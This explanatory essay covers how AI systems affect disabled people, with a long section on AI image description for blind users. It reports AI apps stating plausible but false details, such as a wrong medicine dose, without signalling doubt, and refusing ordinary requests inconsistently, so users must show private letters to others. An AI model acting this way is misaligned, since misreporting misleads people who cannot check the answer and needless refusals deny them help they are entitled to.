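# Three routes by which AI systems affect disabled people: assistive technology, decision tools that fall hardest on them, and general-purpose systems

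## The three routes and why disability is hard for AI systems

Artificial intelligence affects disabled people by three routes. Developers build some systems for them, such as phone apps that read a banknote aloud to a blind shopper. Public bodies and companies use other systems to make decisions, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and those decisions can fall harder on disabled people. Products for the general public, such as voice assistants and chatbots, may work worse for disabled people or shut them out. Researchers began to treat these as one subject only at the end of the 2010s. Until then, work on unfair AI had dealt mainly with race and gender.

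### Where the division comes from

The three routes come from a call for papers for a special issue of *Transactions on Accessible Computing*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), on AI fairness and people with disabilities. The call listed "AI systems designed specifically for accessibility scenarios", such as sign language recognition; "AI tools whose use disproportionately impacts people with disabilities"; and "general-purpose AI systems", where the concern was whether disabled people can use mainstream tools at all. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021), an article for that issue, quotes the call and builds on it.

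As an example of a tool with a disproportionate impact on disabled people, Binns and Kirkham give software that determines who is eligible for benefits. They note that such a tool may be about managing disability without being designed for disabled people, and much of the division between the routes depends on this distinction. A program that scores care needs may deal only with disability, but its customer is the agency that pays for the care.

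Parts of the scheme already existed. Microsoft's research project *AI Fairness and Disability*, which began in October 2018, distinguished mainstream AI tools from accessibility-oriented ones but had no separate heading for decision tools. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop held the same month, where some 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners discussed employment, education, public safety and healthcare. Much of the worry was about software that judges people. The call for papers covered both accessibility tools and software of this kind.

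Two questions separate the routes. Whom did the makers build the system for, and who bears its errors?

Assistive AI is designed specifically for disabled users, and they bear the consequences of its errors. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) lists a banknote reader among the apps that blind people have adopted. If the app identifies a twenty as a five and the user spends it as one, the user loses money and may not be able to see the mistake.

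The customer for a disproportionate-impact tool is an organisation, but the errors affect the people it scores, who did not choose the tool and may not know it exists. Binns and Kirkham give the example of some lenders who report that their models found a link between correct capital letters in a loan application and creditworthiness. An applicant with dyslexia may lose points for writing "london" without a capital, though this may have no bearing on whether they repay. Capitalisation acts here as a proxy, a recorded fact that correlates with disability, so the model can treat disabled people differently even without data on who is disabled.

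General-purpose systems are offered to everyone, and everyone encounters their errors, but the people their makers did not have in mind encounter them most. In 2019, Guo and colleagues gave the example of a smart speaker that does not recognise the speech of someone with a speech disability. They proposed this as a risk to test and did not measure it. A misheard request is a nuisance for most owners, but a speaker that cannot recognise someone's speech is useless to them.

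The answers to the two questions also roughly determine who has a reason to fix the system. A banknote app that misreads notes loses the customers it was built for. A benefits office whose formula awards too little saves money, and learns of the mistake only if claimants appeal. The maker of the smart speaker may lose only one customer in a hundred, so it may have little reason to fix the problem.

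Which route a system belongs to depends on how it is used. The same speech recogniser can caption a video for a deaf viewer, help an employer score recorded interviews, or take orders in a kitchen. Its errors cause different harm in each use, and different people can object to them.

### What counts as a disability

Under section 6 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment with "a substantial and long-term adverse effect" on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. An impairment is long-term if it has lasted twelve months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life. The definition is broad, and Binns and Kirkham list rulings in which courts and tribunals accepted wheelchair use, dyslexia, depression, a peanut allergy and a severe case of eczema as disabilities. *AI Data-Driven Personalisation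 and Disability Inclusion* cites government figures showing that over 11 million people in the UK have a limiting long-term illness, impairment or disability. The rate is 6% among children, 16% among working-age adults and 45% among people over state pension age.

The definition applies only to that Act. According to the Open University's *What is the Definition of Disability in the Equality Act 2010?*, other laws, such as those on eligibility for benefits, define disability differently. A person can therefore count as disabled when suing an employer under the Act but not when claiming a benefit.

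The legal wording draws on two older ideas of what disability is. The medical model treats disability as a diagnosable condition in the person, which medicine tries to fix. The social model treats it as the result of how a person and their surroundings interact. When a wheelchair user can't get up a flight of steps, the problem is their legs under the medical model and the steps under the social model. The United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people leans towards the social model. In the wording Trewin and colleagues quote, disability "results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers".

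In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) show that a developer's model of disability changes what they build. They imagine an AI tool that helps officials review the evidence in a benefits claim. Under the medical model, the tool would search medical records for signs that the claimant meets the criteria for a listed impairment, and recommend more medical screening where the records are insufficient. Under the social model, it would gather evidence of what the claimant cannot do and what they need, and assess whether money would meet those needs. Newman-Griffis and colleagues also describe a relational model, in which disability arises in relationships and is a political identity. A tool based on it would look for missing support and point the claimant to other services. They think none of these tools should make the decision itself.

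The medical and social models can classify the same person differently. Someone diagnosed with chronic pain may meet the medical criteria but, with the right medication and support, face few barriers. Someone with severe arthritis may struggle badly in settings that require a lot of movement, yet have no diagnosis that meets the official definition. Critics within disability studies object that the social model emphasizes surroundings so much that it plays down illness itself, which accessible surroundings do not remove. The social model is also hard to translate into questions on a form. Newman-Griffis and colleagues observe that agencies often fall back on medical definitions, partly because these are already built into their procedures, and software trained on an agency's records will tend to reproduce them.

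Guo and colleagues conclude from the social model that an AI system can lessen disability or add to it, depending on its design. Suppose a railway replaces the buttons on its ticket machines with a voice interface. A passenger who cannot speak could easily buy a ticket the day before but now cannot, although nothing about the passenger has changed.

### The duties that the law imposes

The *Equality Act* defines disability by impairment, but its duties are mostly about barriers. Two of these duties come up often when AI affects disabled people. One is the duty not to discriminate indirectly, which US lawyers call disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In Britain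 the person who sues must also have suffered the disadvantage. The lender's rule about capital letters fits this pattern. The lender would answer that predicting who repays is a legitimate aim, and the dispute would be about whether a scoring rule that marks down dyslexic people is a proportionate way to do it.

The UK Supreme Court held in 2017, in a case against the Home Office, that claimants under this law need to show that a rule disadvantages their group but need not explain why. Binns and Kirkham point out that this is important for machine learning. A claimant who can show unequal results does not have to examine the model to find the cause.

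The other duty is specific to disability. If a rule, a physical feature or the lack of some aid puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, the organisation must take reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. British law calls this a reasonable adjustment, and US law a reasonable accommodation. For example, a job applicant who uses a screen reader, software that turns on-screen text and controls into speech or braille, may need more time on a timed online test because listening to a page takes longer than glancing at it. Giving the extra time would be an adjustment. Courts require more of organisations than the everyday meaning of "reasonable" suggests. Binns and Kirkham cite a ruling that a step can be reasonable if there is "just a prospect" that it will work. But the organisation chooses the remedy, and judges have accepted remedies that the disabled person did not want,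 such as a move to another job.

This duty makes disability law deliberately asymmetric. An employer who favours one sex over the other generally breaks the law, but an organisation may treat disabled people more favourably than others, and often must. Many proposals for fair AI assume symmetry, so their ideal model ignores the protected characteristic. This works badly for disability, because a system that ignores a person's use of a screen reader will treat the extra time it takes as slowness.

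British employers have to make adjustments only once they know, or ought to know, that a worker or applicant is disabled. Service providers and public bodies have to plan ahead for disabled people they have not yet met, which lawyers call the anticipatory duty. In principle this duty suits general-purpose systems well, since the maker of a public service cannot wait for the first complaint. But according to Binns and Kirkham, it covers only how an organisation provides its service and does not oblige it to offer a different one. A restaurant, for example, need not start selling takeaways because a customer cannot come in. Binns and Kirkham cautiously infer that an airline that sells tickets through an AI system would have to offer another way to buy them, while a company whose product is an AI system probably would not have to offer an alternative to it. This inference matters because more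 and more services are of the second kind.

The law's main weakness is enforcement. A disabled person who thinks a system has discriminated against them generally has to go to a court or tribunal, and if they lose a claim against a service provider, they may have to pay the other side's legal costs. Binns and Kirkham conclude that only a minority of disabled people can use the law in practice.

Accessibility is a narrower, more technical notion than these general duties. A product or service is accessible if disabled people can use it, alone or with their own equipment. Websites are usually judged against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard that most web accessibility laws refer to. Its testable rules require, for example, that images have text alternatives and that visitors can work the controls from the keyboard. These rules catch many faults in the page, but they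 hardly cover the accuracy of a model behind it. A site could follow them all and still offer a voice assistant that misunderstands half of what a person with slurred speech asks for. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study with 25 practitioners, starts from this problem, since AI can harm disabled users in ways that existing accessibility categories do not fit.

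### Why averages hide the harm

A developer can usually check whether a system works for women by comparing its results for women and men. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2019), a workshop call for contributions from SIGACCESS (the ACM's group for accessible computing), gives three reasons why the same check is harder for disability. Disabilities take extremely diverse forms, people often keep them private because disclosure invites discrimination, and some are so rare that the people who have them look like outliers instead of a group.

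For example, a service might have 10,000 users, 100 of whom share an impairment. The system fails 30% of the time for those 100 and 2% of the time for the other 9,900. If each person uses it once, it fails 30 times for the small group and 198 times for everyone else, an overall error rate of 2.28%. A manager who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that the system fails fifteen times as often for one group as for the other users.

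The average error rate can fall even as the system gets worse for the smaller group. Suppose an update cuts the error rate for the 9,900 from 2% to 1.5% and raises it for the 100 from 30% to 50%. Total failures fall to about 198 and the overall rate to just under 2%, so the update is a success by the usual measure.

Testing with disabled people helps, but small tests miss many faults. If a system fails people with the impairment 30% of the time, and five of them each try it once, the chance that none of them sees a fault is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The developer needs nine testers to bring that chance below 5%. Recruiting testers at random doesn't solve the problem, because a random sample of 100 users has a better than one-in-three chance of including nobody with the impairment.

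Grouping all disabled users together does not solve the problem either. Suppose 1,600 of the 10,000 users are disabled, in line with the British share of working-age adults, and the system works as well for the other 1,500 disabled users as for anyone else. The error rate for all disabled users is then 60 in 1,600, or 3.75%, against 2% for everyone else. A severe problem for a few people therefore looks like a mild problem for many. In a sample of 500 users, the developer would expect about three failures among 80 disabled people and eight among the other 420, a difference that chance could easily produce. Trewin and colleagues make the same objection to yes-or-no categories of disability. In their example, a badly built testing website does not hinder a wheelchair user but may prevent someone who uses only a keyboard from finishing the test.

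These calculations assume that the developer knows who belongs to the 100, but often nobody has recorded this. Removing names from the data does not make it safe to ask people about disability, because the only wheelchair user in a neighbourhood is easy to identify in an anonymous dataset, as Trewin and colleagues point out. Whether a developer who has such data may legally use it to correct a model is a separate question.

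Data preparation can also remove disabled people from a dataset before anyone trains a model. Trewin and colleagues describe how analysts delete unusual records, assuming they are measurement errors. They also describe how merging two sources can drop anyone missing from one of them, such as a person without fingers when the analyst joins photographs to fingerprints.

They propose using individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar results, to judge systems that select people, rather than group fairness, which compares rates between groups. Even if disability correlates with unemployment in a bank's data, a disabled applicant who has a job should get the same answer as other applicants with jobs. This approach doesn't require a group large enough for statistical comparison, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. If two applicants give identical answers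 on a test and one takes twice as long because of a screen reader, whether they are similar depends on whether time should matter, which is the question in dispute.

Some doubt that better statistics will be enough. Alexandra Reeve Givens, then head of a technology law institute at Georgetown University, asks in the abstract for the Pittsburgh workshop's keynote whether predictive models can ever deal adequately with people who are statistical outliers (SIGACCESS, *ACM ASSETS 2019 Workshop on AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, 2019). Trewin and colleagues answer with practical measures: recruit such people for the design team and the tests from the start, let those affected dispute a decision, and provide a manual override for cases where the model is unreliable. By including the override, they concede part of the point, since they accept that the model will not work for some people.

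### Sorting by harm instead of by route

The three routes classify systems by purpose. Other researchers have classified the damage. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, began with 423 publications, kept 76 papers, nearly all of them from computing venues between 2019 and 2023, and marked every passage in which a disabled participant or a researcher described an algorithm doing harm. They found 175 instances and sorted them into the five categories of an existing general taxonomy:

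- Representational harm is damage to how a group appears, as when text classifiers rate sentences that mention mental illness as toxic.
- Allocative harm is the loss of money or opportunity. One student with an eye condition feared that exam-monitoring software would flag involuntary eye movements as cheating.
- Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some people. A wheelchair user reported that the face login on a Windows computer recognised the user's cat but not the user, unless the user got out of the chair and sat on the floor.
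- Interpersonal harm covers lost privacy, control and well-being. Facebook suggested support groups for traumatic brain injury to a woman who had such an injury and had not disclosed it.
- Societal harm reaches beyond the individual, for instance when signature checks on ballots wrongly reject the handwriting of blind voters.

Three patterns were specific to disability. First, people with sensory disabilities often cannot check an AI system's output, which matters most for blind users of image description. Second, assistive technology is adopted in a rush or forced on people. For example, an organisation that replaces human interpreters with cheap automatic sign language translation can say it provides access while leaving deaf people worse off. Third, algorithms make the medical model seem more authoritative, for example when developers present a system as a way to detect abnormal behaviour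 or get rid of a disability.

Interpersonal harms were the most common, with 61 instances, while allocative harms made up only 10%. Wang and colleagues warn against reading these figures as real-world frequencies, because they chose venues that study individual users, and a person in an interview can describe a suspicious advert more easily than a formula used in a government office. A third of the papers concerned blind or visually impaired people. The categories also have unclear boundaries. Wang and colleagues put the inability to check output under quality of service in their introduction and under interpersonal harm in their results.

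A second taxonomy starts from recorded incidents and reaches nearly the opposite result. In *Toward a taxonomy of negative outcomes from the use of AI-driven systems*, Venkatasubramanian, Hardie and Ranalli (2025) searched eight public databases of AI incidents, with more than 17,700 entries in total, for cases in which an AI system led to a bad outcome for disabled people. They found 79 and grouped them by what happened.

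| Outcome | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying vital resources | 37 | Medicaid formulas in Idaho and Oregon |
| False accusation of a serious offence | 14 | Exam software that flagged autistic students' movements as cheating |
| Disrespecting privacy | 7 | Invasive profiling by Austria's employment system |
| Suppressing voices | 6 | TikTok moderation that held back disabled creators' videos |
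| Providing skewed content | 5 | A chatbot that showed self-harm themes to an autistic teenager |
| Causing distress | 5 | A self-driving bus that hit a visually impaired athlete |
| Fostering prejudice | 4 | A tool that scored sentences about disability as toxic |
| Impersonating disabled people | 4 | Fake images for fraud on social media |
| Limiting access | 2 | Delivery robots that blocked wheelchair users on the pavement |

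The counts add up to 84, more than the 79 cases, so some incidents must belong to more than one group. Denial of resources, which is close to what Wang and colleagues call allocative harm, accounts for almost half of the cases here but a tenth of theirs. The most likely reason is that the teams looked in different places. A lawsuit over cut benefits leaves a public record and ends up in a database, while a door sensor's failure to detect somebody usually doesn't. Both sets of cases are incomplete, and 79 cases among 17,700 entries is so few that under-reporting is the natural explanation, which Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also give.

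The same type of harm can come through more than one route. The 37 denials of resources include 12 in welfare and 10 in employment, which come from decision tools, but also 10 that concern access to technology. Some of these 10 involve companies that falsely claimed their software would make websites work with screen readers, although the software's stated purpose was to help disabled people. Victims can use the type of harm to work out what to ask for, such as money, a corrected record or a working product, and the route to identify who built or bought the system and so has to put it right. In 22 of the 79 recorded incidents nobody took any action to change the system, and in 20 more the outcome was unclear.

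## AI image description for blind people

Image description is a clear example of assistive AI. A blind person photographs a letter, a tin or a room, and an app describes the picture. Users will abandon an app that misleads them only if they find out, and a blind person often has no way to check a description against the picture.

### From a photo to an answer

Current tools run on vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. The model turns the photo into numbers, combines them with the user's question and writes its answer a few letters at a time, choosing at each step from the more likely continuations. Because the choice is partly random, the same photo and question can produce different answers.

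In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe VisionPal, an app they built to imitate Microsoft's Seeing AI. The user takes a photo, and the app sends it to a multimodal large language model with an instruction to describe it in one sentence and leave out whatever would be obvious to a blind person. If the user asks a question, the app sends the photo again with the whole conversation so far, so an early mistake is sent back to the model with every later question.

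Models also fill gaps in an image by guessing. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on photos of household products that blind people had taken. One photo cut off part of the name on a pack of Tide Pods, and two of the models supplied the missing letters correctly. Another model saw the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. The wording of an answer doesn't show which parts the model read and which it guessed. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image does not support. Models can also misread text, for example reading 6 mg as 8 mg, or leave out something important, such as the warning on a medicine.

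A screen reader may mangle a surname or run the cells of a table together, but it works from text that exists on the page, and the user can check a word by having it spelled out. If a model reads the dose on a box as "200 mg", having that spelled out only repeats the model's answer, which may not match the box. The same software can now produce both kinds of speech. According to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*, published in May 2025, Android's screen reader already gave AI descriptions of images that had no text alternative, and users could now ask it questions about them.

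### Apps, glasses and volunteers

The best-known tools are Seeing AI and Be My AI, which are apps for blind people, and general products such as ChatGPT and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera in the frame. In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States about how they identified products. Be My AI was used by 66 of them, Seeing AI by 60, ChatGPT by 33 and the glasses by 25. All of the respondents already used AI regularly and more than 80% had a degree, so the figures are weak evidence about blind people in general.

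Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-class models at the time, so a blind user who switched from a specialist app to a general-purpose chatbot could get the same mistake again.

These tools supplement services in which a sighted person looks through the user's camera. Aira employs trained interpreters, and Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, connects callers with volunteers. In March 2026 Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had reached 1 million blind and low-vision users and 10 million volunteers. Its timeline lists 500,000 users in May 2023, two months after Be My AI launched. The chief executive cited 163 countries and about 16,000 new users a month in the Double Tap interview *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. These figures cover the whole service, including volunteer calls, and do not show how many people use the AI.

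Users still turn to sighted volunteers as well as AI. Half of the people in the survey by Garg and colleagues used a sighted remote helper at least weekly to identify products. Be My Eyes has been combining AI and human help, and its April 2026 newsletter has instructions for calling a trusted contact or a company by voice through Meta's glasses.

### Accurate descriptions and unreliable answers

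Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues presented the most detailed study of everyday use at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers. Between October and December 2024, they gave VisionPal, an app that ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each. Participants used it wherever they liked and could fill in a short survey after each use, which produced 551 diary entries. The researchers compared the model's statements with the photos.

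Each opening description scored 3 if it contained no hallucination, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 505 descriptions got full marks. In an earlier diary study by the same team, an older captioning model averaged only 1.96 on a similar scale.

The follow-up questions went much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that the photo contained enough information to answer.

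| What happened | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partly complete answer, nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Answer with false information | 122 | 22.2% |
| Refusal | 59 | 10.8% |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

These shares include questions that never got an answer. Of the 468 answers the model did give, 122 (26%) contained something false. Requests to read text or graphics were the most common kind, and the model did worst on them. Of 156 such questions, it answered 54 (34.6%) with false information and refused 28. Only 118 got a real answer, so 46% of those answers contained something false.

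The model's errors were small and easy to believe, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose of 200 mg where the label had 100 mg. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it, the app reported none, but a friend standing nearby could see it.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training explains the gap between the scores for descriptions and for follow-up answers. People who rate a model's answers tend to reward the ones that sound helpful and mark down "I am unsure", so the model learns to produce something plausible. That may well be true, but their study did not test it, and its design offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. A one-sentence description makes few claims and was scored only on those, so a model that reports a box of pasta will score 3 out of 3. A user who wants to cook the pasta still has to ask about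 the small print, and the follow-up questions tested the model on details like these.

Despite the app's errors, participants rated their trust in it at 3.76 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of 446 completed surveys gave one of the two lowest trust ratings. Low ratings mostly came from people who had noticed an error, often by acting on the answer, such as the man who received the wrong seat number while boarding a plane. Unnoticed errors did not lower the ratings. One participant gradually stopped checking the answers after a run of good ones. The participants were all experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to rely on the app alone for critical decisions.

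The refusals were inconsistent. The app transcribed one participant's letter, including salary details, but refused to read similar details on another's envelope. It refused to tell one woman the colour of someone's eyes but described other participants' own appearance. One man got past a refusal by accident when he misspelled his question. Developers add such refusals to protect privacy, but they often reduce blind users' privacy, because a person who cannot get the app to read a private letter has to show it to someone else.

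### Blurred, tilted and half out of frame

Some errors come from flaws in the photos. Garg and colleagues took their test photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people had sent to a question-answering service. They kept only photos in which sighted reviewers could confidently identify the product, which left 729 clean photos and 1,130 with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Each of the four models captioned every photo, and the researchers marked all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written them. A caption had to get the product, brand and variety right, so "grilled chicken" for fried chicken counted as wrong.

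| Model | Clean photos | One flaw | Several flaws | All flawed photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% | 36.1% |

A sighted volunteer could have identified every one of these products from the same photo, so the gap between the first column and the others is a weakness of the models, not the photographers. Some 59% of the flawed photos had more than one flaw.

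The test was easier than real life in two respects. It left out photos that nobody could read, which are common. An earlier study by Davis and colleagues, cited by Garg and colleagues, found that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible. The test also asked models to name products, which is easier than reading a dose. Blur that makes small print unreadable can leave a large logo legible, and in several blurred photos the models got the brand right but missed the flavour.

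Some older weaknesses have shrunk. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which Seeing AI and another device read every word of printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. In the product test, GPT-4.1 did no worse on rounded labels than on flat ones, but it only had to name the product.

In the survey by Garg and colleagues, two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a better photo was the hardest part. Most needed two or three photos, and nearly half said that getting the information took two to four minutes. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object into view. Fourteen people praised the beeps, and 27 called them unreliable or gave mixed reviews. Be My AI can report that a picture is unclear, but respondents complained that it gave little help with fixing it. "It's not enough to just say the photo's not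 of good quality", one wrote, pointing out that many users have been blind since birth and have never had to think about how a photograph works.

### Do blind users overrate the descriptions?

For *The AI Quagmire*, a report of the American Foundation for the Blind, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group about accuracy. Between July and October 2025 they surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled adults in the United States, all of whom used AI at least occasionally. People could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the questions, which also covered automated job tests and driverless cars.

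Among people who used AI image descriptions, 56.3% of disabled users and 46.4% of nondisabled users called them mostly accurate. Among people who used AI captions, 50.5% of disabled users and 58.5% of nondisabled users did. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions.

In an experiment by Hong and Kacorri, blind people who used an object recogniser noticed only about half of its errors. Garg and colleagues cite this experiment, as does *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). The latter also cites evidence that blind users find a model's fluent but wrong answers more plausible than sighted evaluators do. Deaf viewers usually have more to go on, because the speaker's lips, the slide behind them or a sentence that makes no sense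 can reveal a bad caption.

But the sample fits this explanation badly. The disabled group included 368 blind or low-vision people and only 88 who were deaf or hard of hearing. About 43% of the group, some 460 people, used captions, so at least four in five of the disabled caption users could hear. Nondisabled caption users can also hear, so they can spot a wrong caption as easily as anyone, yet they rated the captions higher. Ease of detection can't explain that difference, but need might. Someone who glances at captions while listening will forgive a wrong word more readily than someone who can't follow without them, whether because of deafness, ADHD or something else.

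A blind user may also be comparing a description tool with the apps of five years ago, or with no description at all, while a sighted user compares its output with the picture. But in the survey, 91 disabled users of descriptions and 72 disabled users of captions described a mistake that had hurt them or made life harder. That is roughly 19% and 16% of each group, calculated from the survey's percentages. Disabled people were evidently finding plenty of errors in descriptions, though perhaps mainly the ones that had consequences.

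The inference is probably right for descriptions, mainly because of the experiments, but it is weak for captions. Separate ratings from blind users and deaf users would do more to settle the question than comparing disabled with nondisabled people.

### How blind people check an answer

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues studied how blind people check AI image descriptions. Papers by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues summarise the study. Blind people feel or smell the object, take another photo from a different angle, or put the same photo through a second app. They also notice when a description includes something out of place, such as an accordion in a kitchen. For anything serious, they ask a sighted person.

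Each way of checking a description has gaps. People can tell a tin from a box by touch, but not tinned pears from tinned peaches. One respondent to the survey by Garg and colleagues, a woman whose husband is severely allergic to peaches, had an app confuse those two. A second app may run on the same model as the first and make the same mistake. Asking a sighted person defeats much of the app's purpose, and more than half of the respondents said they rarely or never had a person check what an app told them about a product. People discovered several errors by luck. One heard the name of a medicine they knew they had never taken, and another called the pharmacy after noticing that a course of tablets was lasting too long.

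Chen and colleagues built a system to try to make the second-app method quicker. It asks three models the same question three times each, splits the nine answers into single facts, and reports where they disagree. For instance, it might report that a chair is "red, pink, or magenta", with the number of answers supporting each color. Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it. They were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred getting the variations. They also became less confident in the descriptions, which is desirable if they had been overconfident.

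Comparing models' answers reveals only the errors they do not share. In the product test, all four models failed on a blurred, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine. If several models misread a label in the same way, their agreement will make the mistake look correct.

Better models make fewer errors, but users still need to check the output and may get out of the habit. If a tool misreads one label in a hundred, someone who uses it on one label a day has a 97% chance of encountering at least one error in a year, and may have stopped checking by then after months of correct answers.

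### Why people use the tools anyway

The alternative to AI is often another person, and a pregnancy test or a bank letter is easier to show to a machine. Of the 86 people surveyed by Garg and colleagues, 48 said they would mostly or only use AI when personal privacy mattered most, citing embarrassment and the risk that a helper might copy something down. When the concern was what happens to their data, 40 preferred a human, reasoning that one helper can tell only so many people.

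Silverman and colleagues found that 60% of blind and low-vision users of AI image description tools would choose such a tool over a human reader for sensitive information if it neither saved nor shared the image. If the tool passed images to a technology company, 16% would. A model that runs entirely on the user's own device would address this privacy concern, but Llama and Molmo, the two models in the product test that anyone can download and run, did worst on flawed photos.

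The diaries contain many examples of speed and independence, though these benefits are harder to measure. A Paralympic athlete used VisionPal to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A man packing to move house asked it which box had come from a particular shop. A sculptor opened 46 conversations in a fortnight, many of them to learn how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person. Asking a volunteer that often would have been impractical. Participants also accepted imperfect answers when they had no other way to get the information. The app gave one man the wrong order for the buttons above his plane seat, but he still thought this kind of access could change lives.

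People mostly choose sensibly between AI and human help. About two-thirds of the survey's 86 respondents relied on AI for food labels and toiletries. About half preferred a human for finding something in a shop, and 46 preferred a human when safety mattered most.

### Newer models and live video

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer errors on the same photos. Published tests with blind people have not kept up with the newer models. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, March 2026) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. GPT-4o did best at tasks such as counting obstacles and judging where things are relative to each other.

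In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people compared guidance from a purpose-built system with guidance from GPT-5. They preferred the purpose-built system in 62% of responses and GPT-5 in 15%, largely because the purpose-built system was faster. They said they would rather have a quick system that corrects itself than a slower one that is right more often at first. However, they were judging pre-recorded pictures from a safe place, and a correction is little help to someone who has already stepped off the kerb.

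Products have since moved from single photos to live video. Android Authority's *Google's Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Google introduced Guided Vision, a feature of its Gemini Live assistant that describes what the phone's camera shows. According to the announcement, quoted on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple devices, voice feedback will help the user move the camera when the object is out of line. This addresses the framing problem, as does Guided Frame, a camera feature on Google's Pixel phones. Guided Frame now uses Gemini to give blind photographers fuller descriptions of a scene, according to the American Foundation for the Blind.

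Spoken descriptions of live video are hard to use because a listener hears the scene one word at a time, while a sighted person can pick out what matters at a glance. The speech also covers the sound of traffic and footsteps. *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people, who found that existing tools talked too much about the wrong things. All seven who had used AI tools complained of unreliable answers, and one said that the AI fills in what it can't see clearly from the internet and "doesn't even tell me". *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI, a photo app, often gave blind users long answers instead of the detail they wanted. For walking, the blind participants in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind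 and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) asked for a brief overview followed by distances in metres or steps, and had no use for general warnings to watch out for cars.

Zhao and colleagues built a live assistant along these lines on a model from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. It restates the user's goal to itself before each answer and keeps the answer short. It states plainly what it is sure of, hedges doubtful details that matter and leaves out the rest. Nine blind and low-vision people used both it and Doubao's own live video mode to find objects and get around. They succeeded about as often with both, but took an average of 92 seconds with the new assistant and 117 with Doubao's mode.

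The filter is the debatable part. It relies on the model's own confidence, so a label misread with high confidence will get through. Dropping doubtful items also replaces some hallucinations with omissions, which are no easier for a blind user to notice. Participants in the diary study wanted a best guess with a warning instead.

### Who is answerable for a wrong medicine label?

In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI to read a medicine label, although several of the tools warn against it. One participant in the survey by Silverman and colleagues asked an app for the directions on a tube of ointment and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That answer is obviously wrong for an ointment. Reading 100 mg as 200 mg is more dangerous because the wrong dose sounds plausible.

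Several parties contribute to such an error. One company trained the model, another built the app around it, a pharmacy issued a label that only sighted people can read, and the user relied on the answer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend that trainers use examples of good help from human assistants, that developers instruct the model to express uncertainty, and that users have settings to adjust. These recommendations do not settle who is liable when somebody takes the wrong dose.

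The warnings shift risk towards the user, the only person in the chain who cannot check the answer. A claim for compensation would also be hard to prove. The user would need to have kept the photo and the answer, because the same photo may produce the right dose the next time. Disability discrimination law does not fit the app well either, since its maker has offered blind people something they did not have, rather than putting them at a disadvantage compared with others.

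The law applies more directly to the pharmacy. In Britain, service providers must plan ahead for disabled customers, and a print-only label puts a blind customer at an obvious disadvantage. A pharmacy could remove much of that disadvantage without image description. Some respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues had gone back to ScriptTalk, which reads prescription details from a radio tag, so the details don't have to be inferred from an image. If pharmacies decide that accessible labels are no longer necessary because blind people use AI, the technology will have made those customers worse off.

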